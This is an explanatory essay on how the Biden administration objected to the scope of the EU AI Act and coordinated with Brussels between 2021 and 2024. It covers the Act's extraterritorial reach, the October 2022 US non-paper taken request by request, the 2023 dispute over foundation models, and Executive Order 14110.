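# The Biden administration and the EU AI Act: its objections to the law's scope and its coordination with Brussels, 2021–2024

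## How the draft AI Act reached American developers, and where Washington stood

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. It sets duties for the makers and users of AI systems according to how much harm a given use could do, and it also binds companies outside Europe. Many of the largest AI developers are American, so the United States government had a stake in the drafting. The Biden administration publicly supported the law's aims but asked, mostly in private, for narrower rules. Its officials also worked with Brussels on shared terms and methods for managing AI risk.

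### What the Commission proposed

The European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* on 21 April 2021. The proposal regulated uses of AI more than techniques. It distinguished four levels of risk (unacceptable, high, limited and minimal), and a company's obligations depended on the level.

The draft banned uses it classed as an unacceptable risk. These included systems that manipulate people subliminally, or exploit their age or disability, in ways likely to harm them. They also included social scoring by public authorities, and police use of live facial recognition and similar tools in public places, with exceptions such as the search for a missing child. The draft added no obligations for the lowest-risk systems, such as spam filters and AI in video games. According to the European Parliament's summary of the proposal,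 the vast majority of AI systems fell into that group. Limited-risk systems carried a duty to disclose, so that people would know when they were talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake.

Most of the law's requirements applied to high-risk systems. A system could be high-risk either because it was a safety component of a product that already required checks under EU law, such as a medical device, a machine or a toy, or because its use appeared on a list of sensitive areas. *AI Regulation*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts eight of these areas, including education, law enforcement, border control and employment. The maker of a high-risk system had to use suitable training data, keep technical documentation and logs, make human oversight possible, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy and security. Before selling the system, the maker had to carry out a conformity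 assessment, a check that the system met these requirements.

The assessment requirement was less strict than it sounds. Brookings' *Machines learn that Brussels writes the rules* pointed out in 2021 that makers of most systems on the list would do the assessment themselves, and only facial identification would need an outside assessor. But the fines for the gravest breaches were steep, at up to €30 million or 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher.

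The draft split these duties between providers, who carry most of the burden, and users. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, to put it on the EU market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. A user is any person, company or public body that operates a system under its own authority for professional purposes. The user of a hiring tool is therefore the employer, and the job applicant has no role under these definitions. The final Act calls the user a "deployer" but keeps the meaning.

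### Two routes to a company in Ohio

Article 2(1) fixes the law's territorial scope. In the 2021 draft it covered:

- (a) providers who place AI systems on the EU market or put them into service there, wherever the providers are based;
- (b) users located in the EU;
- (c) providers and users located outside the EU, where someone uses the system's output in the EU.

An American company could come under the law through point (a), the market route, or point (c), the output route. The market route is ordinary product law, like the rules that require an American toymaker selling in France to meet European toy standards. The output route is less familiar because it depends on where the result of a computation is used rather than where the product that performed it is sold.

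The Commission explained its reason for point (c) in recital 11, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but recitals create no duties of their own. The Commission worried that without point (c), a European company could circumvent the law by sending its data to a contractor abroad, having an unchecked system process it there, and bringing back only the result.

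Suppose an employer in Munich wants to use an Ohio firm's software that reads job applications and scores each candidate. Hiring is on the high-risk list. If the firm sells the employer a licence and the employer runs the software in Munich, the firm is a provider placing a system on the EU market, so point (a) applies and the firm needs a conformity assessment before the sale. The employer is a user in the EU under point (b).

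Now suppose the software never leaves Ohio. The employer sends over the applications, the firm runs them on its own servers, and a ranked list comes back. This takes more steps:

1. Has the firm placed its system on the EU market? On the Commission's own account in recital 11, a contract like this can leave the system outside the EU altogether: nobody markets it, puts it into service or uses it there. So point (a) does not apply.
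2. Is there an output? The draft listed predictions, recommendations and decisions as outputs of an AI system. A candidate's score is at least one of these.
3. Does anyone use the output in the EU? The employer does, when it decides whom to interview in Munich.
4. Point (c) therefore applies, and the law binds the Ohio firm even if it has no office, server or product in Europe.

Brookings called this an "effects" test and noted that it could reach companies with no market presence in the EU.

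The case is harder if the Munich staff log in to a website hosted in Ohio and run the scoring themselves. That looks like supplying a system for use on the EU market, so the market route probably applies. It is also unclear whether the output route covers the firm as a provider or as a user. The draft defined a provider by its aim of placing a system on the market or putting it into service, and defined both acts by reference to the EU market. On a literal reading, a firm that built its tool only for American customers would not be a provider. It would still be a user, because it operates the system under its own authority, but users had much lighter duties.

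The most awkward case involves a customer the Ohio firm thinks is purely American. Suppose the firm scores applicants for a company in Chicago, which forwards the list to its Munich office. Someone has now used the output in the EU, and the Ohio firm may never find out. The final text partly addresses this problem. Under recital 22 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the law reaches foreign companies to the extent that the output is "intended to be used" in the Union. But the article itself, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, has only "used". *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope* (2024) called the difference slight but material. The Ohio firm could argue that it never intended the output to be used in the EU, but this might not succeed because an article outranks its recital. The recital's example also became broader in one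 respect, since the final version drops the 2021 condition that the system's effects fall on people in the EU.

American complaints in October 2022 included undefined terms in the draft's rules on scope. The US government's own activities were less exposed, because the draft exempted foreign public authorities using AI under agreements on police and judicial cooperation with the EU or its member states, as well as purely military systems.

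### From proposal to law

The Commission, the EU's executive, drafts legislation but cannot enact a law like this one. The Council, made up of ministers from the national governments, and the directly elected Parliament amend the draft and must agree on a single text. *Artificial intelligence act*, a European Parliament briefing on the proposal, explains that the two legislate on an equal footing.

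The member states take turns chairing the Council for six months each. The country chairing it, called the presidency, writes the compromise drafts that the other governments discuss. A foreign government that wants different wording can therefore lobby the Commission, the current presidency, the other member governments, or the rapporteurs, who are the members steering the bill through Parliament. The rapporteurs for the AI Act were Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, whose names appear at the top of the European Parliament's *Draft Compromise Amendments on the Draft Report* (2023). Once the Council and Parliament each have a position, their negotiators meet with the Commission in closed talks known as trilogues.

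| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission publishes the proposal |
| 29 November 2021 | Council presidency (Slovenia) issues a compromise text |
| July–December 2022 | Czechia holds the Council presidency |
| 6 December 2022 | Council adopts its position, the "general approach" |
| 9 May 2023 | Draft compromise amendments in Parliament's lead committees |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position |
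| 9 December 2023 | Negotiators reach political agreement |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament approves the agreed text |
| 21 May 2024 | Council approves it |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |

The general approach matters most for the American non-paper, which dates from about two months earlier. The dispute over foundation models, the large models behind chatbots, came to a head between June and December 2023. The 2021 proposal had no separate rules for such models, but the final Article 2(1)(a) names them as "general-purpose AI models". The European Commission describes a staggered schedule for the Act's duties, not all of which applied at entry into force.

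### Washington's starting position

The United States had nothing comparable in 2021. A survey by the Trans-Atlantic Business Council (2021) lists two executive orders from the Trump years, one promoting AI research and standards and the other covering the federal government's own use of AI, along with a White House budget office document that gave ten principles for agencies considering AI rules. That guidance was cautious about regulation. Weiner, in *TTC in Context*, a commentary for the German Marshall Fund, quotes its instruction that agencies avoid steps that "needlessly hamper AI innovation and growth". Congress was considering narrower bills, such as ones on facial recognition, but not a general AI law. In September 2026, Axios (2026) reported that the country still had no sweeping federal AI rules.

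The Ohio firm was also subject to American law. In April 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, warned companies that biased algorithms could break existing statutes. That October the agency that enforces employment discrimination law announced an initiative on AI in hiring. Brookings' *The EU and U.S. are starting to align on AI regulation* listed these steps alongside others in housing and finance and found that the list was beginning to resemble the EU's high-risk uses. It suggested that American agencies might regulate these uses first in practice, since the AI Act was years from enforcement. The comparison is fair on subject matter but weaker on method, because applying anti-discrimination law to a hiring tool is quite different from requiring its maker to document and assess it before the first sale. Looking back, the Center for American Progress said the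 Biden administration had relied primarily on existing laws, industry buy-in and voluntary guidelines.

The main voluntary guidance was the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Commerce Department, was developing in 2021 and published in January 2023. The framework divides risk management into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. The Ohio firm would decide who in the company answers for the scoring tool (govern) and write down what the scores are for and whom they affect (map). It would then test, for example, whether the tool makes more mistakes about women than about men (measure), and decide whether to fix, restrict or withdraw it (manage). A company preparing for the AI Act would do much of the same. But no company has to adopt the framework, no regulator checks the results,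 and the company itself decides how much risk is acceptable. Despite this difference in legal force, the Joint Roadmap on AI (EU-US Trade and Technology Council, 2022) lists both NIST's work and the AI Act as material to build on.

The administration's public reaction to the Commission's proposal was friendly and very short. In an April 2021 tweet quoted by CSIS, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan welcomed the proposal and promised to work with allies on "trustworthy AI that reflects our shared values". Brookings saw the statement as a possible basis for transatlantic cooperation, while Weiner read it more cautiously as a sign of potential interest. Weiner's reading seems right, because Sullivan endorsed a goal but took no position on any article, so the administration could later object to the scope rules without contradicting him.

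On 10 June 2021, a group of trade associations sent Sullivan and the president's economic adviser, Brian Deese, the *Multi-Association Letter on EU Digital Policies* (2021). They asked the administration to steer European digital policy and to "push back" where it threatened American jobs and competitiveness. The letter concerned EU digital policy as a whole. By autumn, according to Weiner, some US leaders were encouraging the EU to keep its AI rules narrow and avoid unnecessary trade barriers.

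### A council without legal force

The trade associations had timed their letter for a summit in Brussels five days later, on 15 June 2021. The European Council's *EU-US summit, Brussels, 15/06/2021* (2021) records that the leaders agreed there to establish the Trade and Technology Council (TTC). The EU had suggested such a body the previous December. CECIMO's *Renewed Transatlantic Partnership* says the TTC's goals include avoiding new technical barriers to trade, developing compatible standards, and cooperating on regulation, with "convergence" where possible.

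The TTC first met in Pittsburgh on 29 September 2021. Three members of Biden's cabinet (Antony Blinken, Gina Raimondo and Katherine Tai) chaired it with two of the Commission's executive vice-presidents, Margrethe Vestager and Valdis Dombrovskis. Ten working groups did the detailed work. AI fell mainly to the group on technology standards and to a group on the misuse of technology, whose tasks included social scoring and projects on trustworthy AI. The passages on AI that DLA Piper (2021) quotes from the meeting's statement repeat Sullivan's April wording almost exactly. They also commit both sides to the view that regulation should be proportionate to the risks of each use. Both governments could comfortably sign this, because the Commission could point to its four levels of risk and Washington could cite the same sentence when it thought the high-risk category too wide.

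None of this was binding. Under paragraph 5 of the White House's *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council Inaugural Joint Statement* (2021), cooperation in the TTC does not affect either side's regulatory autonomy. The Council of the EU's *Draft EU-US Joint Statement of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council* (2022) went to the member states under the procedure for "non-binding instruments". The officials involved also lacked the power to promise more. Commissioners can propose a law, but Parliament and the Council decide what it contains, and in the United States only Congress, not cabinet members, can legislate. The TTC could not change Article 2, but it could influence what officials on both sides meant by their terms, and perhaps the technical standards that companies would later follow.

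To make requests about the wording of the law itself, diplomats can instead use a non-paper, an unsigned, unofficial document that a government circulates to share its views without formally committing to them. The sender can propose exact changes and still deny that they are its official position, and the recipients can adopt a suggestion without answering a formal demand from a foreign state. Governments rarely publish non-papers, so outsiders usually learn of them from leaks.

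## The October 2022 non-paper, request by request

The American non-paper on the AI Act reached the press within weeks. Euractiv's *The US unofficial position on upcoming EU Artificial Intelligence rules* (2022) reported that the US government had sent it to selected officials in some EU capitals and at the European Commission. Much of the non-paper's substance and wording repeated feedback that the government had given EU lawmakers in March 2022. A spokesperson for the US Mission to the EU declined to comment. The digital policy group Open Future posted the whole document and quoted one passage in *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022) on 24 October.

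The full text of the U.S. government's *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions* comments under ten headings on the Czech presidency's third compromise text, which came in two parts. The first part covered Articles 1 to 29 and reached Vienna on 16 September, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Presidency third compromise text* (2022). The second part, the Council of the EU's *Third Presidency compromise text* (2022), followed on 23 September and covered the articles on general-purpose AI and the rest of the law.

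US officials responded to the first part and wrote about the second as if it had not yet appeared. They may have finished most of their comments before 23 September. Some of their requests concerned wording that the Czechs had already changed. For example, they objected to a clause under which technical standards would "strengthen the Union's digital sovereignty", because they feared it would shut out non-European products. By then, the Czechs had replaced "digital sovereignty" with "open strategic autonomy".

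### Scope and the definition of AI

The non-paper objects to the law's reach outside Europe in a single sentence. US officials warned that the draft left room for a broad, extraterritorial reading because it did not define "output" or "used in the Union". They did not propose wording of their own or ask the EU to drop the output provision, which covers the Ohio firm when an employer in Munich relies on its scores.

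This request failed. Article 3 of the final Act defines dozens of terms, but neither of these. Recital 12 lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as outputs, which helps clarify the term but does not define it. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an EU law that amends the Act, left Article 2(1) unchanged.

The United States objected that the draft's definition of an AI system still covered software "not sophisticated enough to merit special attention", such as systems that follow hand-written rules. It suggested as a model the definition in US rules on federal agencies' use of AI, which it described as close in spirit to the OECD's but more specific. The US definition is not obviously narrower than the draft's, because it includes any "intelligent software agent" that achieves goals by planning and reasoning, and a program built from hand-written rules could do that.

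The Czech draft of 23 September already had a sentence in recital 6 excluding systems that only carry out rules written by people. US officials welcomed the recital's description of AI but wanted it in Article 3, where it would be legally binding. The final Act keeps the exclusion in a recital, now recital 12. The definition in Article 3(1) depends on whether a system "infers" from its input how to produce an output.

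Suppose the Ohio firm's software gives every applicant two points per year of experience and five for a degree. People wrote the whole formula, so the software should fall outside the Act, but it would be covered if it had learned its scoring from records of past hires. Expert systems are harder to classify, because specialists write hundreds of rules and a program combines them to reach conclusions that nobody wrote down. The Commission tried to clarify the boundary in its non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), first published in February and formally adopted in July. According to Privacy World's *Understanding the scope of artificial intelligence (AI) system definition* (2025), the guidelines exclude spreadsheets, simple averages used as forecasts, and chess programs that rely only on a classical search method. Data Protection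 Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) points out that expert systems may still be covered. Washington therefore got an exclusion for the simplest rule-based software, but it is in the guidelines rather than the article, and it doesn't extend to all software whose rules are written by people.

### Who decides that a system is high-risk?

Washington wanted regulators to assess each system individually rather than rely on a list of uses, considering the threats to it, its vulnerabilities, and the likelihood and size of any harm. It added that human rights impact assessments could help in particular contexts, and that companies should be able to appeal if they believed the law had wrongly classified them as high-risk.

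A list of uses could easily cover both the Ohio firm's scoring tool and a program that only copies each applicant's work history into a standard form, because employers use both for hiring. An individual assessment would probably treat them differently.

The final Act keeps the list but adds an exception. Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights and meets one of four conditions, such as performing only a narrow procedural task or doing preparatory work for a human assessment. The form-filling program could qualify, but the scoring tool could not, because the exception never applies to systems that profile people. The provider decides whether its system qualifies, but it must document its reasoning and register the system. The Act creates no special appeal against a high-risk classification, so a company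 that disagrees with a regulator has to rely on general product rules and the courts.

Agence Europe's *Czech Presidency of EU Council wants to review European Commission's powers* describes member states' worries that broad wording would catch harmless systems. The Czech presidency responded with the exception, which covered systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a human decision. Washington welcomed it, but Estonia objected in the Council of the EU's *Member State comments on first part of third compromise proposal on AIA*, arguing that tools which merely advise a human decision-maker had caused some of the worst rights problems so far. Estonia also pointed out that a provider often cannot know how its customers will use a system, and might write "accessory use only" into its contracts to escape the law.

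Estonia also wanted to delete a new clause on weighing a system's benefits, arguing that "fundamental rights cannot be traded off" for a benefit. The clause, which Washington had praised, survived in Article 7(2), but it applies only when the Commission changes the list of high-risk uses.

### Duties that follow control

The non-paper's comments on general-purpose AI attracted the most attention. The earlier draft of the Act would have applied some high-risk requirements to any provider whose general-purpose system might be put to a high-risk use. US officials called this "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible". They reasoned that a provider may know little about who will later use its system or for what, and so cannot keep assessing risks that depend on the context of use.

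Washington asked the EU to separate the duties of a general purpose AI tool's original maker from those of whoever turns it into a high-risk system, and to consider how much control the maker has over that use. A maker with a lot of control could still have duties. Euractiv summarized this as a demand for "a broader exemption for general purpose AI". That describes a likely effect, since many makers would have escaped most of the burden, but the request itself was more limited.

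US officials also recommended deleting the provisions on sharing information with later developers if those provisions forced companies to reveal trade secrets. Otherwise they wanted the wording clarified, and they thought companies should receive compensation for any disclosure.

Washington was arguing against an older draft. The Czech draft of 23 September had already stopped applying the high-risk requirements directly to general-purpose AI. Under that draft, the Commission would decide later how to adapt them, after an impact assessment that considered technical feasibility.

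The final Act follows the American position on who must comply, but follows it less closely on what information makers must share. If an employer sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants, Article 25(1) makes the employer the provider of a high-risk system, with the duties that go with that. The chatbot's maker is no longer the provider of that system, but it must cooperate. Under the 2026 amendment, this includes supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. The amendment also adds fines for breaches. A maker can avoid the duty to cooperate by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The Act protects trade secrets in this exchange but gives the maker no right to payment. It also puts separate duties on the makers of general-purpose models, which were the subject of the 2023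 dispute.

### Police, borders and foreign governments

The non-paper's first and most detailed section is about cooperation between governments. US officials thought the draft's exemption for foreign authorities, in Article 2(4), was too narrow in two ways.

First, the draft treated border management as separate from law enforcement. If an American border agency used AI to assess a traveller and passed the result to a European counterpart, the agency might have to comply with the Act and share sensitive information with EU regulators. The officials warned that many US agencies "will likely stop sharing". Second, the exemption depended on formal agreements, but much police cooperation takes place without one, and new agreements would take years to negotiate. Washington wanted the exemption to cover a wider range of cooperation with democracies outside the EU.

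The United States got part of what it asked for. The final Article 2(4) covers "international cooperation or agreements", so a formal treaty is no longer essential. But the cooperation must still concern law enforcement or justice, and the foreign country must now provide adequate safeguards for fundamental rights. The Act has no separate exemption for ordinary border management.

US officials had several fallback requests in case the EU refused to widen Article 2(4). One concerned live facial recognition and similar tools in public places, which the draft let police use against a "specific and substantial" threat. Washington preferred "credible" to "specific", with security at major public events in mind. The final Article 5 keeps "specific" and adds "imminent" for threats to life, but its separate test for terrorist attacks also covers a "genuine and foreseeable" threat. Washington also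 wanted one EU-wide rule on authorizing such tools, but the Act lets each member state decide.

NIST was considering risk assessment standards, and as another fallback, the United States asked the EU to accept an assessment based on them as compliance with the Act. Euractiv mentioned the request under international cooperation but described it as an alternative to the self-assessments that the Act requires, which makes it sound like an option for companies. The U.S. text limits it to "intergovernmental cooperation with other democratic States", so a company could not have used it to sell software in the EU. The final Act contains no such equivalence, even for governments.

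### Source code, standards and the AI Board

Several other requests concerned how regulators would apply the law. The table sets them against the articles that the European Parliament and Council adopted.

| Subject | What Washington wanted, and why | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Source code of high-risk systems | A definition of when access is "necessary", a say for the owner and an appeal, to prevent inconsistent decisions across the EU | Article 74(13) allows access on a reasoned request, if it is necessary and other checks have failed or fallen short. It does not define "necessary" |
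| Trade secrets held by regulators | Strong protection, and the return or destruction of material after use | Article 78 requires security measures and deletion of data that authorities no longer need |
| Deepfakes in films | Disclosure in the credits, to protect artistic freedom | Article 50(4) requires disclosure in a way that does not hamper enjoyment of the work |
| Technical standards | Joint standards, or the use of American ones, to avoid trade barriers | Article 40 tells standard-setters to consider international standards that fit EU values, but gives American bodies no role of their own |
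| AI Board, where national authorities coordinate | Input for the US government, and places for like-minded countries at least in a sub-group | Article 65 gives each member state one representative. Others can attend by invitation |

Press accounts were least reliable on the Board and standards. Euractiv reported that Washington had proposed the stakeholder sub-group, but US officials had only noted that the Council's draft created one and asked for places in it. CEPA, a Washington think tank, published a shorter version of the story and added that the US wanted the Board to stop individual countries from imposing a veto, which the non-paper does not mention. CEPA also took a background remark by Euractiv's reporter, about the EU shutting other countries out of standard-setting, and presented it as "the US view".

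Washington also warned that products would reach the European market late if the Act applied before independent assessors were ready. This was a good prediction. The 2026 amendment postpones the high-risk duties, citing a heavier burden than expected from late technical standards and delays in setting up national assessment systems. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, including hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

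The amendment also addresses a related American concern, that makers of AI medical devices would face two overlapping sets of rules. The Commission can now limit duplicated requirements where another product law protects people at least as well, and it has until August 2027 to specify the cases.

### Was Washington repeating industry's case?

Euractiv noted that the leading makers of general-purpose AI were large American companies, and the U.S. government's arguments on this subject sound a lot like theirs. In a joint statement on 27 September 2022, ten trade associations, including BSA (2022), which represents business software companies, urged the EU to keep general-purpose AI out of the Act. They said including it would overturn the risk-based approach and impose "virtually impossible" obligations on low-risk AI. The non-paper makes both points in similar language. The U.S. Chamber of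 Commerce (2021) had already asked in August 2021 that responsibility pass to whoever gives a general tool a high-risk purpose.

AmCham EU, a lobby for American companies in Europe, made similar requests about other parts of the law. Its *AI Act updated position* (2022) called for a definition of AI in line with the OECD's, a narrower high-risk category and recognition that providers may not see how customers use their systems. The paper came out in November, after the non-paper, so Washington cannot have copied it, but the two positions had much in common.

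But BSA and AmCham EU wanted no obligations on general-purpose AI, whereas the US government wanted obligations based on how much control each company had over a system. AmCham EU also defended companies' right to assess most high-risk systems themselves, while the non-paper accepted that some products would need an outside assessor and asked for enough time to find one.

Other requests had little to do with companies. A software firm gains nothing obvious from an exemption for border agencies or a looser test for facial recognition at public events, and human rights impact assessments could even give it more work. The charge that the non-paper echoed industry is fair for general-purpose AI and, to a lesser degree, for the definitions of AI and high-risk systems. But industry influence does not explain the section on government cooperation, where American agencies were protecting their own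 methods and access to European partners.

### Why a match does not prove influence

The number of requests that appear in the final Act is not a measure of American influence. The exclusion for human-written rules, the softer approach to general-purpose AI and the removal of "digital sovereignty" were all in the Czech text of 23 September, before the date on the non-paper, so the October document cannot have caused them. The March feedback might have, but companies and some member states were pressing for several of the same changes.

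Even a change made after the non-paper may have had other causes. The Council of the EU's *Fourth Presidency compromise text* (2022), dated 19 October, limited the deepfake rule to protect artistic freedom, much as Washington had asked. But the Czech presidency wrote that it had based this draft on member states' written comments and on bilateral contacts with them. Its September draft had already restored language on free expression to a recital.

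American influence could equally be missing from the official record. Washington sent its non-paper to some of the governments whose comments the Czechs were collecting, and any of them could have submitted an American suggestion as its own. If wording from the non-paper appeared in a government's comments only after it received the paper, that would be much better evidence of influence than a similar article in the final law.

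The wider wording of Article 2(4) is perhaps the most plausible case of American influence. Companies had little reason to ask for it, and the September draft still referred only to agreements. But European police forces also benefit from information that American agencies share informally, and their governments could have wanted the change without prompting from Washington.

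## The 2023 dispute over rules for foundation models

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after the non-paper. The Biden administration had argued that a company's duties for general-purpose AI should depend on how much control it has over the final use. In 2023 the European Parliament decided to regulate the models themselves, whatever people used them for.

### Duties on the model itself

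In Parliament's terms, ChatGPT was a product, and GPT-4, a model behind it, was a foundation model. The definition that the legal blog Inside Privacy quotes covers any AI model "trained on broad data at scale", designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. It sets no minimum size. Before putting such a model on the EU market, the provider had to meet a new Article 28b, which required it to:

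- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks that remained;
- check its training data for suitability and bias;
- test the model's performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity;
- follow standards for reducing energy use;
- give documentation and instructions to companies building on the model;
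- run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) explained that providers of models that generate text, images, audio or video also had to build in safeguards against output that breaks EU law and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

Suppose the Ohio firm rebuilds its scoring tool on a language model from a developer in California. Under Article 28b, the developer would have to meet every requirement on the list, even if its customers used the model only for low-risk tasks such as writing birthday cards. The Ohio firm would not, because Article 28b applied to providers of foundation models and not to their users, as Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) points out. The firm would still be responsible for the hiring tool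 as a high-risk system. Neither company could avoid these obligations by moving abroad, because Parliament's text applied regardless of where a company was established, according to Peters (2023), in *European Parliament Reaches Agreement on its Version*.

Parliament adopted this position on 14 June 2023. GALA (2023), a network of advertising lawyers, gives the vote as 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions.

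### The Chamber of Commerce writes to the TTC

American business had objected before Parliament settled its text. On 21 March 2023 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) set out its objections in a letter to the TTC's American and European co-chairs.

The Chamber wanted narrower bans, and especially objected to proposals in Parliament for a broad ban on biometric identification by private companies. It opposed applying the high-risk requirements to all general-purpose AI, because this could deprive Europe of useful low-risk systems. It asked the EU not to apply the law outside its territory or ban exports, and to leave export controls to general trade legislation. It also wanted the EU to remove the provisions on access to source code and data. It argued that regulators should instead test what a system does, because opening up a company's code and data would expose both to hackers and industrial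 spies.

The Chamber had feared that the high-risk requirements would apply to every general-purpose system, and Parliament did not go that far. But the Chamber had also objected to treating purpose-neutral technology as "an entirely new class of AI systems", and Article 28b came close to doing that.

### A divided administration

On 31 May 2023, as American and European officials met in Sweden, Bloomberg reported that the Biden administration was split over how strictly to regulate tools such as ChatGPT and the image generator Dall-E. According to the extract in OODA Loop's *ChatGPT’s Riskiness Splits Biden Administration on EU’s AI Rules*, some White House and Commerce Department officials supported the strong measures that the EU was proposing, while national security officials and some in the State Department thought that aggressive regulation would put the United States at a competitive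 disadvantage. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous people involved in the discussions.

A summary by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, dropped the word "some" and put the White House and Commerce on one side and State on the other, which made a disagreement among officials look like one between departments. National security officials also work in the White House, so the split may not have followed departmental lines. Kliment concluded in *Regulate AI, but how?* that the United States wasn't sure what it wanted. The voluntary code of conduct announced at the Swedish meeting did not require Washington to take a side on Article 28b.

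In a piece for CEPA that spring, Hadrien Pouget, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, advised the United States to bring Europe "targeted suggestions", and it had sent some by October.

### The State Department's analysis

On 6 October 2023, Bloomberg reported on a State Department analysis of Parliament's text. BSA (2023) credits the story to Peter Martin, Jillian Deutsch and Anna Edgerton. Outsiders know the analysis only through press reports that quote from it, though the full 2022 non-paper is public.

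State Department officials found several of the rules on large language models "vague or undefined", according to The Next Web's *EU’s AI Act will hurt smaller companies, US warns* (2023). They also objected that Parliament was focusing on the risks of developing models rather than the risks of using them. They expected compliance costs to favour companies that could afford them. Akin's *EU AI Act Could Limit Competition* (2023) quotes a warning that the rules would hold back AI research and investment in the EU, "limiting the competitiveness of European firms". Mintz's *Foreshadowing Biden’s AI Executive Order?* (2023) quotes the officials' prediction of weaker productivity growth, "potentially leading to a migration of jobs and investment to other markets". The officials' feedback included line-by-line edits to some provisions.

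Press accounts present these warnings with different degrees of certainty. The Next Web wrote that the law would "only benefit big players", while PYMNTS's *US Redlines EU’s AI Act* said the law might inadvertently favour them. The second version fits the quoted passages better, since the one about jobs includes the word "potentially". The accounts also differ on who received the document. PYMNTS names EU lawmakers, who could still change the text in the trilogues, while The Next Web refers only to "EU heads".

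Europeans had some reason to be suspicious of the State Department's analysis. In May, officials inside the administration had worried that regulation would harm American competitiveness, and now the department was warning that it would harm Europe's. If AI jobs left Europe, many would presumably go to the United States. Both worries could be sincere, because Parliament's rules would have bound American companies selling in Europe as well as European ones, but the department emphasized the harm its readers cared about most.

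### Do compliance costs favour large firms?

The basic argument is sound, because a fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. Suppose that documenting and testing one model costs €1 million, however many customers it has. That is 20 percent of annual revenue for a start-up with revenue of €5 million, but 0.002 percent for a company with €50 billion. The law firm Fieldfisher described Parliament's documentation obligations as extremely extensive overall.

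But most start-ups build products on other companies' foundation models rather than training their own, and Article 28b imposed no duties on them for doing so. It would even have saved them some work, since the model's maker would have had to supply documentation they could use in their own assessments. The companies most at risk were small developers training modest models, and Parliament's definition had no exemption for size.

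The warning about jobs moving abroad is weaker. A French developer that moved to California would face the same rules as soon as it offered its model in Europe. It could avoid them only by giving up its European customers, which would be a large loss for a company whose customers are mostly there. Some investors might still prefer a country with fewer rules at home, so some jobs could still move.

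There was also disagreement about what large companies wanted. The Chamber, which represents many of them, opposed new rules for general-purpose AI. According to The Next Web, executives of some of Europe's biggest companies told EU institutions in June 2023 that the draft would endanger competitiveness. Yet according to Pouget (2023), in *Biden’s AI Order Is Much-Needed Assurance for the EU*, many Europeans thought that dominant American AI companies were behind the calls for stricter requirements because tough rules would protect their lead. A company can oppose a rule that raises its costs and still gain if the rule hurts its rivals more, so lobbying positions don't resolve the disagreement.

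Limiting the strictest duties to the largest models meets much of the cost objection. PYMNTS reported in October 2023 that the EU was already considering extra, tiered rules for the biggest systems. Under the final Act, a model is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and so to need the strictest duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). As a rough illustration, chips assumed to perform 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need 2.5×10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or about 7 million chip-hours, to reach that threshold. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the training would cost about $14 million. An additional €1 million for testing would be noticeable but unlikely to decide whether the project goes ahead.

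The threshold applies to each model regardless of company size, however, so a well-funded start-up can cross it while a large company's smaller models stay below it. As chips get cheaper, more companies will also cross it unless the Commission raises it, which the Act allows.

### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defence, to require developers of the most powerful models to tell the federal government about their training runs, how they protected the finished models from theft, and the results of tests in which people deliberately try to make the models misbehave. Ten days earlier, Mintz had expected the order to rely on voluntary guidelines, so the mandatory reporting went further than some observers in Washington anticipated.

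The order is somewhat at odds with the State Department's objection to regulating development. A developer had to report on a large training run before anyone had used the model, and the duty was the same however the model would later be used. The administration had accepted that some risks come from what a model can do, and that a government may need to know about them before the model is released.

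The administration can be partly defended on the grounds that the order required developers to provide information. It did not require them to reduce risks to democracy, use less energy or pass an assessment before selling a model, as Article 28b would have required or encouraged. An official could consistently support reporting on the largest training runs and oppose detailed rules on how to build every foundation model, but that position is narrower than preferring to regulate use rather than development. A simpler explanation, based on the split reported in May, is that different officials shaped the two documents.

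Pouget argued that the order reassured the EU. Some member states worried that rules for foundation models would hold back young European developers, such as Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, while Washington left its own companies alone. For these states, the voluntary commitments that the White House had obtained from AI labs were "cold comfort". The order showed that the United States would impose enforceable requirements too, and the EU's negotiators could borrow its technical definitions. Pouget also acknowledged that the president could use only powers that existing laws gave him, and that new legislation from Congress remained crucial.

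The order may have reassured European governments, but in November 2023 the EU's three largest member states, France, Germany and Italy, still jointly opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Their opposition was probably a bigger obstacle to Article 28b than US objections, because they had votes in the Council.

The order and the final Act both used training computation to identify the most powerful models. The order's general threshold was 10²⁶ operations, ten times the Act's 10²⁵, so a model trained with 3×10²⁵ operations would exceed the European threshold but not the American one.

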